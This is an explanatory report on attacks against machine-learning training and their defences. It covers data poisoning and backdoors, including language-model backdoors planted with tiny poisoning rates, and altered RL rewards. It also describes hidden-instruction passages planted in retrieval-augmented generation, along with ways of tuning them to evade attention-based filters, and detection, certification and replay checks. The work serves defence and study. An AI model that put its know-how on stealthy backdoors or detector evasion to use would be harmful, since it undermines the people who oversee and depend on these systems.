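Kathrin Grosse and colleagues asked people who build AI systems what a third party could access, and reported the results in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They collected 271 anonymous responses to a 43-question survey between April and July 2023. They recruited unpaid respondents through personal contacts, social media and online communities. About half of the respondents had models in production, and roughly three-quarters worked for companies based in Europe or North America.

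The next table shows how many respondents gave third parties the access that each of the most studied attacks requires. Evasion means giving a trained model an input that causes an error. Model stealing means copying a model by studying its outputs. The two inference attacks reveal facts about the training data.

| Attack | What a third party must reach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
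| Backdoor | Training data and the model's inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, knowing the model | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion, not knowing the model | The model's inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | The model's parameters | 4.8% |

About a quarter of respondents skipped at least one question about access. The shares are percentages of all respondents, including those who skipped questions, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

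Few respondents let outsiders reach their training data directly, but many collected data that outsiders could have written. About half used some public data or did not know how much they used, 30.3 per cent used none, and 20.7 per cent did not answer. Respondents also depended heavily on other people's software, with 88.8 per cent using open-source code and 48.1 per cent fine-tuning third-party models.

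These figures show that poisoned documents and compromised software could plausibly get into many systems. They are less informative about the other cases, because the published results do not cover altered rewards, the random numbers used in training or user ratings. Grosse and colleagues treat data-ordering attacks as a software problem and call them complex, because the attacker must first get a tampered library onto the victim's machine.

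Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have too much access. In a survey of 16 poisoning papers, 13 had changed between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data. Few respondents to Grosse and colleagues' questionnaire took that share of their data from public sources. The criticism applies less to later work on language models, where poisoning 0.00016 per cent of the training data was enough to create a backdoor. Grosse and colleagues also did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about companies that build on somebody else's language model.

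### Cheaper ways to do harm

An attacker who could interfere with a model's learning may still prefer another method. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers weigh the resources an attack needs against what they would gain, and usually use simpler methods than those in research papers. A model is one component of a larger system, and an attacker can often bypass it by exploiting a weakness elsewhere. The few recorded attacks Apruzzese and colleagues found mostly involved guesswork or rules of thumb.

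They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks the hard part of an attack is engineering a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, and that the optimisation takes comparatively little effort. The same applies to the reward attack, where building software that works inside an unfamiliar system takes more effort than searching for δ. Automated programming could reduce that effort, so the argument may be weaker now than it was in 2022.

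Apruzzese and colleagues also describe systems whose decisions an outsider never sees clearly. A spammer on Facebook may not find out whether a model blocked a post, or may find out only after an unpredictable delay. Many published attacks use the model's responses to improve step by step, so late or ambiguous responses leave them without reliable feedback.

Research does not reflect such conditions well. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. About 80 per cent used benchmarks in their experiments, and 63 per cent focused on computer vision.

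Their own case studies concern attempts to get spam, phishing pages or malware past a finished detector, so they are only indirect evidence about interference with training. The cost argument also fits criminals better than other attackers. Neither the state intelligence agency in the precedent for tampered random numbers nor the unhappy intern in the alleged sabotage at ByteDance would have been looking for the cheapest way to make money.

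### Rare or unnoticed

Hidden attacks can go unreported, and Grosse and colleagues accept that their figures may understate the real threat, since respondents could describe only the routes they knew about. They also mention their earlier study, which found cases of training-data poisoning in practice.

Practitioners rated how likely they thought they were to notice an attack on a scale of 1 to 100. The answers could not be used because they spread evenly around 50, much as they might if people were guessing. This is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to trust that a system is safe just because nobody has noticed an attack.

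Companies give these attacks low priority, perhaps because the attacks are rare, but they may only seem rare because hardly anyone looks for them. A search that finds nothing is better evidence of rarity than no search. In one of Apruzzese and colleagues' case studies, a security company examined phishing pages that had confused its detector and found no evidence of the kind of optimised input that researchers study. Carlini and colleagues also looked for misuse of expired domains in two image datasets and found none.

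How much a clean audit proves depends on what share of attacks the audit can detect. Suppose auditors check 300 randomly chosen training runs, find no tampering, and know from planting their own attacks that their method catches half of all attacks. They could then be 95 per cent confident that attackers had tampered with fewer than about 2 per cent of runs. If the method caught only one attack in 50, the same result would be compatible with tampering in half of all runs. Incident reports cannot replace such an audit, because they include only attacks that somebody noticed.

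For some cases, the evidence may no longer exist. Anyone with a copy of an old dataset can search it for poisoned documents years later. But investigators can check for altered rewards only if the developer saved the rewards where the attacker could not reach them, and for tampered random numbers only if the developer saved the seed and the software in the same way.

### Measuring how well an attack hides

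Li and colleagues had no detector, but they plotted the learner's estimate of its progress, calculated from the rewards it received during training, alongside the same estimate based on true rewards. In navigation under the Persistent Attack, the learner's estimate rose above that of an unattacked learner, while real performance stayed modest. In Half-Cheetah under the same attack, the estimate rose as real performance fell. These are single representative runs, but they show how an owner who relied on the learner's estimate could be falsely reassured. Testing the policy in a simulator that the attacker did not control would have revealed the problem.

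The choice of measurement matters as much for backdoors. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (October 2026), Behrad Tajalli and colleagues measured ten attacks on image classifiers. They looked for footprints, or measurable differences between clean and backdoored behaviour, in the input picture, the network's features (its internal representation of the picture) and its parameters. A parameter footprint is large when the backdoor depends on a few unusual parts of the network.

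No attack left the smallest footprint in the input, the features and the parameters all at once. Across 76 combinations of attack, dataset and amount of poison, the rank correlation between input and parameter footprints averaged −0.28 within each dataset, so attacks that changed the picture less tended to leave slightly more evidence in the parameters. The correlation was −0.09 between input and feature footprints, and 0.42 between feature and parameter footprints.

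On CIFAR-10, the DFBA attack's trigger barely changed the picture, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. But it changed the network's internal activity about 29 times as much as any other attack's trigger did, because DFBA puts the whole backdoor into one channel per layer.

Another attack, Grond, may have the opposite problem. It aims to avoid making any channel unusually influential, and on three of the four datasets its most influential channel scored lower than the clean model's. A defender who knew the normal range might find such low scores suspicious, just as an operator might notice that false alarms had stopped. The study had only one clean model per dataset, so it can't show how unusual the low scores are.

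A small footprint can also mean that the attack failed. When BppAttack poisoned 5 per cent of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, its trigger worked 98.4 per cent of the time, and one measure of the feature footprint was 1.36. With 0.3 per cent poisoned, the footprint fell to 0.049, but the trigger worked only 4.7 per cent of the time. Reporting only the footprint would make a failed backdoor look well hidden. Leaving out the weaker attacks did not change which attack had the smallest footprint in each place.

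Many of these measurements require the trigger, the poisoned pictures or a clean model for comparison. A defender usually has none of these, and so might miss an attack even if it leaves a large footprint.

### Whether a strong effect must leave a trace

In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) argue that some attacks can't be both effective and well hidden. They study language models that look up passages before answering a question (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The attacker plants a false passage among those the model finds. This is a test-time attack, but the reasoning may help with poisoned training data.

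Suppose the model retrieves ten passages, nine supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. If the model gives that wrong answer, the one passage must have had unusual influence, and a defender who can measure influence can look for such passages.

Choudhary and colleagues estimate influence from attention, the weights a model places on each part of its input as it writes. They add up the attention each passage receives and divide by the total for all passages. Ten equally influential passages would each score 10 per cent. If one scores x points more and the others share the loss equally, the variance of the scores is

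x²/9

The filter removes the highest-scoring passage when the variance exceeds 26.2. In this simplified case, that happens when one passage receives more than about 25 per cent of the attention, two and a half times its equal share.

The filter often worked well. In one test on Llama 2, a single passage with hidden instructions controlled 88.2 per cent of answers without the filter and 1.6 to 5.0 per cent with it, depending on the version. The filter was less effective on a smaller DeepSeek reasoning model, where the same attack's success rate fell from 49.6 per cent to 10.3 to 25.6 per cent. In a few tests on that model, the filter slightly increased the attack's success, so attention is an imperfect measure of influence. The argument also depends on most retrieved passages being benign and at least two containing the right answer.

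The researchers then designed attacks to evade the filter. These succeeded up to 35 per cent of the time, but the attacker had to know the model's internals and the exact honest passages. Preparing a passage for a single question took up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours), about a thousand times as long as the ordinary attack. An attack with a lightweight version and a stealthy version may therefore have no version that is both.

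The argument carries over to training when poisoned data has to compete with honest data, as false medical claims do. A backdoor with a rare trigger competes with almost no honest data, so a few hundred documents can control what the model outputs after the trigger without affecting much else. Altered rewards also avoid competition, because all the rewards in a batch change together and none stands out.

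An attack can have a large effect without leaving a trace that anyone can find, as Franzmeyer and colleagues showed. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether an attack on RAG could leave a trace that exists mathematically but takes too much computation to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that backdoors this hard to detect can exist in two simple types of model.

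## Defences and how to test them

If defenders can't detect some attacks, they need other protections too. They can keep attackers away from the data the system learns from, or train the system in a way that limits the harm when some of that data is false. These approaches stop different attackers, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

### Protecting the channel

The attacker in the 2022 paper alters rewards on the connection between the simulator and the learner. Message authentication, a standard security technique, protects this connection. The simulator and the learner share a secret key. The simulator uses the key to compute a short tag for each reward, and the learner repeats the calculation when the reward arrives and checks that the two tags match. An attacker without the key can change the reward but can't compute a matching tag. The tag should also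 cover the state, the action and the step number, because otherwise the attacker could move genuine rewards from good steps to bad ones.

With tags in place, an attacker who controls only the connection can at most interrupt the training, which the owner would notice. But the 2022 paper also covers malware inside the training system. If the malware can read the key, or change rewards after the learner has checked them, the tags are useless. The tags also don't help against a customer who leaves a false rating, because the message really does come from that customer.

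Digital signatures protect software in a similar way. An installer that accepted only packages signed by PyTorch, or only a package whose fingerprint the developer had recorded earlier, would have rejected the fake torchtriton. But a signature shows only who released a file and that it has not changed since. A malicious publisher can still sign a tampered rollout buffer, or a game-playing agent that loses on purpose.

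The trainer should commit to the shuffles and random numbers used in training by publishing a hash of the random seed before training starts. Once the trainer reveals the seed, anyone can check it against the hash and recompute the order in which the learner should have seen the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) includes a method of this kind among its protocols for proving which data produced a model. A dishonest trainer could still try thousands of seeds and commit to the most harmful one. One remedy is to combine the committed seed with a public random number generated after the commitment.

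| Case | Ordinary measure | What it stops outright | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered rewards | Authentication tags | Changes on the connection | A malicious simulator, or malware that has the key |
| Harmful data order | Committed shuffle, checked batch by batch | Changes to the order during training | A committed order that somebody chose for its harm |
| Tampered random numbers | Committed seed, recomputed on a clean machine | Numbers that the seed doesn't produce | A seed that somebody chose for its harm |
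| Compromised software | Signatures and recorded fingerprints | A fake or altered package | A malicious publisher, or one whose key an attacker has stolen |
| Poisoned public documents | Fingerprints of each file | Changes made after the fingerprint | Text that was false from the start |
| Manipulated user feedback | Accounts and rate limits | Nothing outright, though they raise the cost | Real users who lie |

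Ordinary security therefore works best in the three cases that need privileged access. It does least against poisoned documents and false feedback.

These measures also assume that developers know which parts of their systems need protection. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, note that developers often can't see how others produced the datasets and pretrained models they use. They suggest starting from a system's assets instead of from known attacks. For each asset, the developer records what an attacker could do, such as reading part of it or changing it freely, and then traces the consequences. Someone who can freely change the training data, for example, can influence the model but can't set its parameters directly. The developer also has to write down and justify any assumptions about the security of outside components. They list eight types of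 asset, including datasets, model parameters and hyperparameters. Neither rewards nor random numbers are a separate type, so a team that followed the list mechanically could overlook two of the six cases.

### Learning from partly false rewards

Corruption-robust RL is designed to learn well even when some rewards are false. A common approach is to ignore extreme values. Suppose the delivery robot has tried a route ten times and the true reward was 0.7 each time, but an attacker has lowered four of the rewards to −0.3.

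| Method | Estimated reward for the route |
|---|---|
| Average all ten | 0.30 |
| Discard the lowest and the highest | 0.33 |
| Discard the four lowest and the four highest | 0.70 |

The last method recovers the true value but uses only two of the ten trips. Honest rewards usually vary, so a robot that discarded this much data would need many more trips to tell a good route from a bad one. Discarding rewards also works only if most of them are honest, but the attacker in the 2022 paper changes every reward in a record.

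Researchers studying corruption-robust RL often prove how much performance a learner can lose for a given amount of corruption. Sasnauskas and colleagues note that many of the algorithms have no practical implementation or experimental results. They tested one that does, with discouraging results. The learner chose among ten options whose average rewards depended on two shared features, and the attacker could alter 40 per cent of the rewards. The table shows the regret (lower is better).

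| Algorithm | No attack | Attacker trained against that algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, a standard method | 3.5 | 35.2 |
| A corruption-robust version of LinUCB | 2.9 | 35.4 |
| Transformer without adversarial training | 3.4 | 71.4 |
| Transformer with adversarial training | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The method designed to resist corruption did no better than the standard one. Adversarial training again worked far better. Its regret was lower under attack than without one, but the difference is within the margin of error.

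Adversarial training had less of an advantage in harder environments. In the grid world with two goals, natural policy gradient, a standard RL method with no special defence, scored 241.7 without an attack and 228.9 against an attacker trained against it. The adversarially trained transformer scored 242.2 under attack, a difference within the margin of error, but it adapted within a single episode, whereas the standard method trained for 100. In a small three-dimensional world that the agent saw through images of 25 by 25 pixels, the transformer scored 112.7 without an attack and 104.8 with one, with margins of error of 24 and 16 points. The researchers regard this as evidence that the method scales, but the evidence is weak.

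### Certified limits on the damage

An experiment can show only that a defence withstood the attacks the researchers tried. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack within a stated budget. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) provides one for policies learned from a fixed collection of past episodes.

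Their method borrows from differential privacy, which developers use to hide any one person's record in a dataset. Random noise in each training update prevents a few records from having much effect on the result. This hides individuals, but it also limits what a poisoner can achieve. If J is the expected reward of a policy trained on clean data, a policy trained on poisoned data has an expected reward of at least

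e^(−ε) (J − bδ)

Here b is the highest possible reward, δ is a small allowance for failure, and ε measures how much the poisoned episodes can influence the result, so it rises with their number and falls with more noise. Suppose a delivery robot would earn 16 after clean training, ε is 0.69 and δ is negligible. No attack within the budget could then reduce its expected reward below 8. Conversely, if the owner has already trained on suspect data and the robot earns 16, clean data would have given it at most 32.

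Liu and colleagues also certify individual decisions by calculating how many poisoned episodes it would take before the policy might choose a different action. The next table compares their average number for two Atari games with that of an earlier method, COPA.

| Game | Training method | Reward without an attack | Poisoned episodes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No noise | 20.1 | No certificate |
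| Freeway | Noise level 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | Noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Breakout | No noise | 385.4 | No certificate |
| Breakout | Noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |

At a similar reward, the new method tolerated about six times as many poisoned episodes as COPA in Freeway, but only slightly more in Breakout. The Breakout dataset contained 3,648 episodes, so 7.6 episodes is about 0.2 per cent of it. In both games, stronger guarantees meant lower rewards when there was no attack.

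The paper's summary makes a more dramatic comparison, reporting that the new method keeps at least half the reward in Freeway with up to 7 per cent of the data poisoned, against 0.008 per cent for COPA. The COPA figure can't be a share of the same dataset, because that dataset had 976 episodes. Seven per cent of them is about 70 episodes, but 0.008 per cent is less than a tenth of one. COPA also certifies the reward of particular episodes, which the researchers had to cut to 400 steps in Freeway, whereas the new method certifies a policy's expected reward. The figures for individual decisions allow a fairer comparison.

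The guarantee has other limits. It covers only a chosen number of poisoned episodes, and no useful choice would cover an attacker who altered every reward. The method also requires training many policies, 50 per game in these experiments. It assumes that the noise is random, so an attacker who controlled the random number generator could undermine the certificate, as they could with randomised smoothing.

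### Defences that learn from simulated attacks

A defender often doesn't know which attack to expect. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in federated learning, where some of the devices that send updates to the central server may be malicious. Tao Li and Quanyan Zhu, who co-wrote it, also wrote the 2022 paper on reward attacks. Here they use meta-RL as the defence.

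The server's defence is a policy that chooses three settings in each round. These settings control how the server filters the updates and cleans the combined model. The defence has the same structure as MAML, with types of attack as the training tasks. The server first simulates many attacks on artificial data and looks for a starting policy that adapts well to each of them. During the real training, it adapts this policy to whatever it encounters. In the full version, the simulated attackers also learn the best response to the defence. The defence failed when either the simulated training or the later adaptation was removed.

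In the main comparison, 100 devices trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and each single attack used 5 to 20 malicious devices. Each cell below gives the classifier's accuracy, then how often the backdoor worked, both in per cent. With ten classes, chance alone would produce a backdoor rate of about 10 per cent.

| Attack | No defence | Two existing defences combined | Meta-RL defence |
|---|---|---|---|
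| None | 71 / 10 | 71 / 11 | 71 / 10 |
| Ruin the model (IPM) | 14 / 3 | 67 / 10 | 69 / 6 |
| Ruin the model (LMP) | 11 / 12 | 71 / 10 | 71 / 4 |
| Backdoor (BFL) | 71 / 100 | 71 / 11 | 71 / 1 |
| Backdoor split among devices (DBA) | 70 / 78 | 66 / 99 | 67 / 28 |
| LMP and DBA together | 11 / 18 | 60 / 84 | 69 / 21 |

The meta-RL defence did well against mixed attacks, which existing defences handled badly, but this version had been trained against each of the attacks in the table. Against a new attacker that used RL to adapt, it adjusted slowly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and failed on CIFAR-10. The full version, which had been trained against adaptive attackers, handled the new attacker on both datasets.

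Even the full version of the defence did not reliably remove backdoors. It removed them when the server had the trigger and the target label, but a real server would rarely have either. With an unknown trigger, the backdoor still worked nearly half the time at the end of training. Trying to reconstruct the trigger during training improved the result. The researchers fixed the random seeds to make the comparison fair, so the results don't show how much the defence's performance would vary between training runs.

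The defence also needs protection. It learns from rewards that the server estimates from artificial data, so an intruder who could alter those estimates might attack it as they could any other meta-RL system.

### Problems that resist attack without a defence

Some learning problems don't need a special defence against certain attacks. *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, from April 2026, identifies which linear Markov decision processes are among them. In these processes, the expected reward of an action is a weighted sum of known features, and the probabilities of what happens next are also linear in those features.

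The attacker in this paper wants the learner to adopt a target policy. An attack succeeds if, as the number of episodes grows, the learner follows that policy in all but a vanishing share of them and the average change to the rewards per episode shrinks toward zero.

To find out whether such an attack is possible, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* looks for false weights that satisfy three conditions:

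1. In every state the target policy visits, its action looks better than each alternative by at least ε.
2. The target policy's actions keep their true rewards.
3. The weights stay within a fixed limit. For d features, the square root of the sum of their squares is at most √d.

Let ε* be the largest margin that any such weights allow, which standard optimisation software can calculate. An attack is possible if and only if ε* is greater than zero.

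Under the second condition, the attacker leaves rewards unchanged once the learner behaves as intended. If ε* is positive, the attacker changes rewards only when the learner tries something else. A competent learner does this less and less often, so the total change to rewards grows slowly. If ε* is zero or negative, leaving the target policy's rewards unchanged lets the learner discover that some alternative is at least as good. The learner keeps returning to that alternative, and the attacker has to keep changing rewards.

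Suppose a delivery robot chooses between a half load, which earns a reward of 0.4, and a full load, which earns 0.8. The attacker wants it to carry half loads. In one version of the problem, the robot predicts rewards from the load alone, with feature values of 0.4 and 0.8 and a true weight of 1. In the other, it also uses motor heat, which is 0 for a half load and 0.6 for a full one. Motor heat doesn't affect the reward, so its true weight is 0.

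| Features | Best false weights | Apparent reward, half load | Apparent reward, full load | ε* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Load and motor heat | 1 and −1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With one feature, the true reward for a half load fixes the weight at 1, so the robot correctly predicts 0.8 for a full load. If motor heat is added as a second feature, the attacker can make the robot wrongly predict that a hot motor lowers the reward. This irrelevant feature makes the problem vulnerable, so how engineers describe a problem to the learner can affect its security.

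The researchers tested the theory on deep RL using three standard control tasks: Mountain-Car, Half-Cheetah and Pendulum. They trained neural networks to produce an approximately linear description of each task, then calculated ε*. Training is random, so the same task sometimes gave a vulnerable description and sometimes a robust one. They collected 100 of each and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes. In Half-Cheetah, the attacker wanted the simulated robot to run backwards.

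| Task | Predicted vulnerable: attacker reached its goal | Predicted robust: attacker failed to reach its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain-Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The predictions were accurate for the learned descriptions, but the original tasks are not linear. The paper's theoretical section says the result might not hold for those tasks, which fits the evidence better than the conclusion's claim of accurate predictions for the original environments.

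"Robust" also has a narrow meaning here. The proof shows that at least one standard learner resists, but not that every learner will. It covers attackers who have a limited budget and want the learner to adopt a particular policy. The attacker in the 2022 meta-RL paper only wants the learner to do badly and never stops altering rewards, so that attack could still work on a problem that is robust in this sense. An owner might use ε* to compare ways of describing a problem before training, but it isn't a general security rating.

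### Replaying part of the training

A developer who pays another company to train a model may want evidence that the company did it properly. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes that the trainer save regular checkpoints and, where necessary, the state of the random number generator, so that a verifier can repeat chosen parts of the training. Repeating all of it is rarely practical because it would take as much computation as the original training, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out.

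*SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking the integrity of research on deep learning, sets out the order of events:

1. The trainer divides the run into segments and, after each pass through the data, publishes a hash that commits to the checkpoints.
2. A random number that did not exist before the commitment determines which segments the verifier will check.
3. The trainer keeps those segments and deletes the rest, which saves storage.
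4. The verifier restores the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the recorded one.

The checker chooses which segments to check only after the trainer has made its commitment, so the trainer can't limit its tampering to segments that nobody will check. The comparison has to allow for tiny rounding differences between computers, so *SciCheck* measures the discrepancy relative to how much the model changed during the segment.

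How well this works depends on how much of the training the attacker changed. If a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier checks 30 of them, the check takes about 3 per cent of the original computation.

| Segments the attacker changed | Chance that the check includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 3% |

An attack that runs throughout training would be hard to hide, but a brief one would usually go undetected. One example is the harmful data order that undid much of a model's progress in a single epoch, although an owner could detect it by comparing the order used with the one committed to beforehand.

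Replaying a training run detects only departures from the recorded procedure. If the verifier repeats the calculations with rewards that an attacker has already altered, the results will match. To catch the change, the verifier has to regenerate the rewards with a trusted copy of the simulator. A tampered library can also go undetected if the verifier uses the same library. Poisoned documents and dishonest ratings will always pass, because the recorded run really did train on them.

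Very small changes may also fall within the verifier's allowance for rounding. In a simple gradient step, multiplying rewards by 0.98 changes the update by only 2 per cent, so a verifier who tolerated a 5 per cent discrepancy would miss it.

Choi and colleagues describe another check, which relies on a model's tendency to overfit temporarily to examples it has just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the data the trainer claims to have just used, the claim is doubtful. They report that their methods caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those known from earlier research on proving that a trainer had done the work. This check is better suited to finding missing data than secret additions, because a verifier can test only examples it already has.

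### Clean tests and false alarms

Owners can also look for the effects of an attack, for example by testing the trained policy in a simulator the attacker can't reach. For a MAML policy, the test should include the adaptation step. A clean test will usually miss a backdoor, or a false belief about a subject the test doesn't cover.

An anomaly detector learns the normal range of some measurement, such as the average reward or the size of the gradient, and raises an alarm when a run leaves that range. It needs no description of the attack. But attacks may be so rare that most alarms are false, even with a good detector.

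Suppose a company carries out 1,000 training runs and an attacker interferes with one of them. The detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of honest runs. On average, it will raise 0.95 true alarms and 0.05 × 999 = 49.95 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

0.95 / (0.95 + 49.95) ≈ 1.9 per cent

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

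| Runs attacked, out of 1,000 | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 100 | 95% | 5% | 68% |

When attacks are rare, reducing a detector's false alarms makes a large difference, but raising its detection rate to 100% hardly helps. A paper that reports only the detection rate therefore leaves out the most important figure, the false-alarm rate.

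A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if the company follows it with a more thorough check. In the original example, the detector would cut the number of runs to investigate from 1,000 to about 51. The company could then replay larger parts of those runs with a trusted simulator and clean software. If staff had to investigate every alarm by hand, they might start ignoring alarms before they reached the real one.

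### What a systematic investigation would involve

Li, Lei and Zhu called for a systematic investigation of defences but didn't say what it should contain. The results so far suggest seven requirements.

Each test of a defence should start with a stated threat model, including what access the attacker needs and how hard that access would be to get. A defence that works against someone who controls a network connection may be worthless against someone with a password to the training system.

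Researchers would then test every attack against every suitable defence on several tasks. Results from separate papers can't be compared in this way because the papers use different attack budgets and tasks. Testing six attacks against five defences and an undefended learner on four tasks, with ten training runs per combination, would take 1,440 runs. Another 240 runs without an attack would show how much each defence reduces performance in normal use.

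Tests have to use adaptive attacks, meaning attacks redesigned for each defence. The transformer trained only on fixed alterations looked well protected until it faced an attacker that changed its behaviour over time.

Each training run should use a different random seed. With ten runs per condition, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between conditions of about 1.3 standard deviations, measured across runs. For the same chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, they would need about 64 runs per condition. The papers on data order and meta-RL often used only one.

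Measuring a false-alarm rate takes even more runs. If a detector raises no alarms in ten honest runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 honest runs without an alarm. Researchers can do this many runs with a small simulated robot but not with a large language model, where they would have to test the detector on parts of a run and argue that the results carry over.

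Researchers should report how much a defence reduces performance on clean data alongside every result, because the reduction affects the system's owner every day, even if no attack ever comes. They should also report the extra computation the defence requires. Some tests have to use systems as large as those in use. Testing every combination at that size would be too expensive, but researchers could run the full set on small systems and repeat only the most informative tests on larger ones.

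Recent surveys and experiments cover parts of this programme. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews research from 2021 to 2025. It classifies attacks by whether they target states, actions, rewards or the model, and sorts defences into groups such as adversarial training, robust learning and detection. The main needs it identifies for future work are defences that generalise better, use less computation, and are easier to scale and explain. A survey like this can organise existing results but can't make experiments with different budgets and tasks comparable.

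| Requirement | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stated threat model | A method based on assets, from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | Rewards and random numbers as assets; the cost of gaining access |
| Attacks crossed with defences and tasks | Seven learners against six trained attackers, from Sasnauskas and colleagues; six defences under six attacks, from *Meta Stackelberg Game* | A shared test covering several of the six cases |
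| Adaptive attacks | Tests in both of those papers | Adaptive attacks on replay and on reward monitoring |
| Repeated training runs | Ten replications in the work on transformers | Repeated runs of the 2022 attacks on MAML |
| False-alarm rates | Results for tests of random numbers | Results for detectors of altered rewards |
| Cost to clean performance | Results for adversarial training and for certificates | Comparisons on the same tasks, including the cost of computation |
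| Deployed scale | Poisoning attacks on language models with up to 13 billion parameters | Defences against altered rewards in systems of that size |

No published benchmark appears to meet all seven requirements. The work on transformers comes closest to meeting them for altered rewards, but it used a main model with only four layers and tested attacks after release instead of during training. A useful next experiment would repeat the 2022 attacks on MAML with many random seeds, with and without normalised advantages, and measure how often a range check, a clean test and a replay with a trusted simulator catch them. The policy networks are small enough for a university laboratory to run thousands of times.

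## Who is harmed and who is responsible

Most defences cost money, require extra computation or reduce accuracy, and the developer decides whether to accept these drawbacks. When an attack succeeds, much of the damage can fall on people who had no part in that decision and may not know the system exists.

### A small loss that falls on one group

Suppose a hospital uses software to decide which patients should see a doctor at once. Each year 5,000 of its patients need urgent care, and 500 of these belong to a smaller group, such as people describing their symptoms in a second language. The software normally misses 4 per cent of urgent cases both inside and outside this group, or 200 a year in total. If an attacker interferes with its training so that it misses 8 per cent in the smaller group, twenty more patients a year go without urgent care, all from that group, but the overall miss rate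 rises only from 4 to 4.4 per cent.

A cruder attack could make the software miss half of all emergencies, and staff might switch it off after three days. The table compares this attack with the subtler one. For the smaller loss, it shows the times the hospital would need for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the change, with a false-alarm rate of five per cent.

| Problem | What the hospital watches | Time to detection | Extra missed emergencies by then |
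|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all emergencies missed | Nothing in particular | 3 days | 19 |
| Smaller group's miss rate doubles | Each group's miss rate | 7 months | 11 |
| Smaller group's miss rate doubles | The overall miss rate | 4 years 3 months | 86 |
| The same, but the hospital hears of only half the misses | The overall miss rate | Almost 9 years | 175 |

The cruder attack does far more damage per day, but the hidden one harms more than four times as many patients in total if the hospital watches only the overall rate. Even these detection times are optimistic, because they assume the hospital knows the normal rate exactly and nothing else changes for years.

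As Ganesh and colleagues showed in small networks, an attacker could cause such a shift through data order alone.

The supplier may have little financial reason to prevent a stealthy attack. Suppose a safeguard costs £300,000 a year, and without it there is a one-in-twenty chance each year of an attack that causes 20 missed emergencies. On average the safeguard prevents one missed emergency a year, so it is worth buying if a missed emergency does more than £300,000 of harm. But the supplier will compare the price with its own losses, such as compensation and cancelled contracts. It can expect smaller losses from an attack that is harder to detect, and none if nobody discovers the attack.

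### When nobody can tell an attack from a mistake

The attacker deserves most of the blame, but the victims may never learn who it was, or even that there was an attack. After the tampering, the triage software misses 40 emergencies a year in the smaller group, about 20 of which it would have missed anyway. For any one of these patients, the chance that the tampering caused the miss is about one half. Civil courts in many countries require claimants to show that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused their harm. All 40 patients could narrowly fail that test, even though the tampering harmed about 20 of them.

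Asking what each party could have prevented or checked therefore makes more sense than waiting for proof of the cause. The developer chooses the data sources, tests the model and decides which records to keep. A developer that kept no trustworthy copy of the rewards or random seeds shouldn't benefit from the resulting uncertainty. A supplier should be responsible for whether its package, dataset or simulator matches its description, although it can't test every way customers use the product.

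An organisation that deploys a learning system usually can't inspect its training, but it can see the results. A hospital, for example, can find out which patients turned out to be emergencies, which the developer often can't do. The hospital is therefore largely responsible for comparing error rates between groups, provided the developer tells it that the comparison is necessary.

More than one party can be at fault for the same failure. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and users taught it to produce racist tweets. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) points out that Microsoft let Tay update itself from live data without human approval. The users did the damage, but Microsoft could have made it much harder. Because the damage was public and obvious, Microsoft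 withdrew Tay within a day.

### Whether most companies need robust models

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should focus on general security before trying to build robust models, which outsiders can't easily manipulate. Training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and the model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

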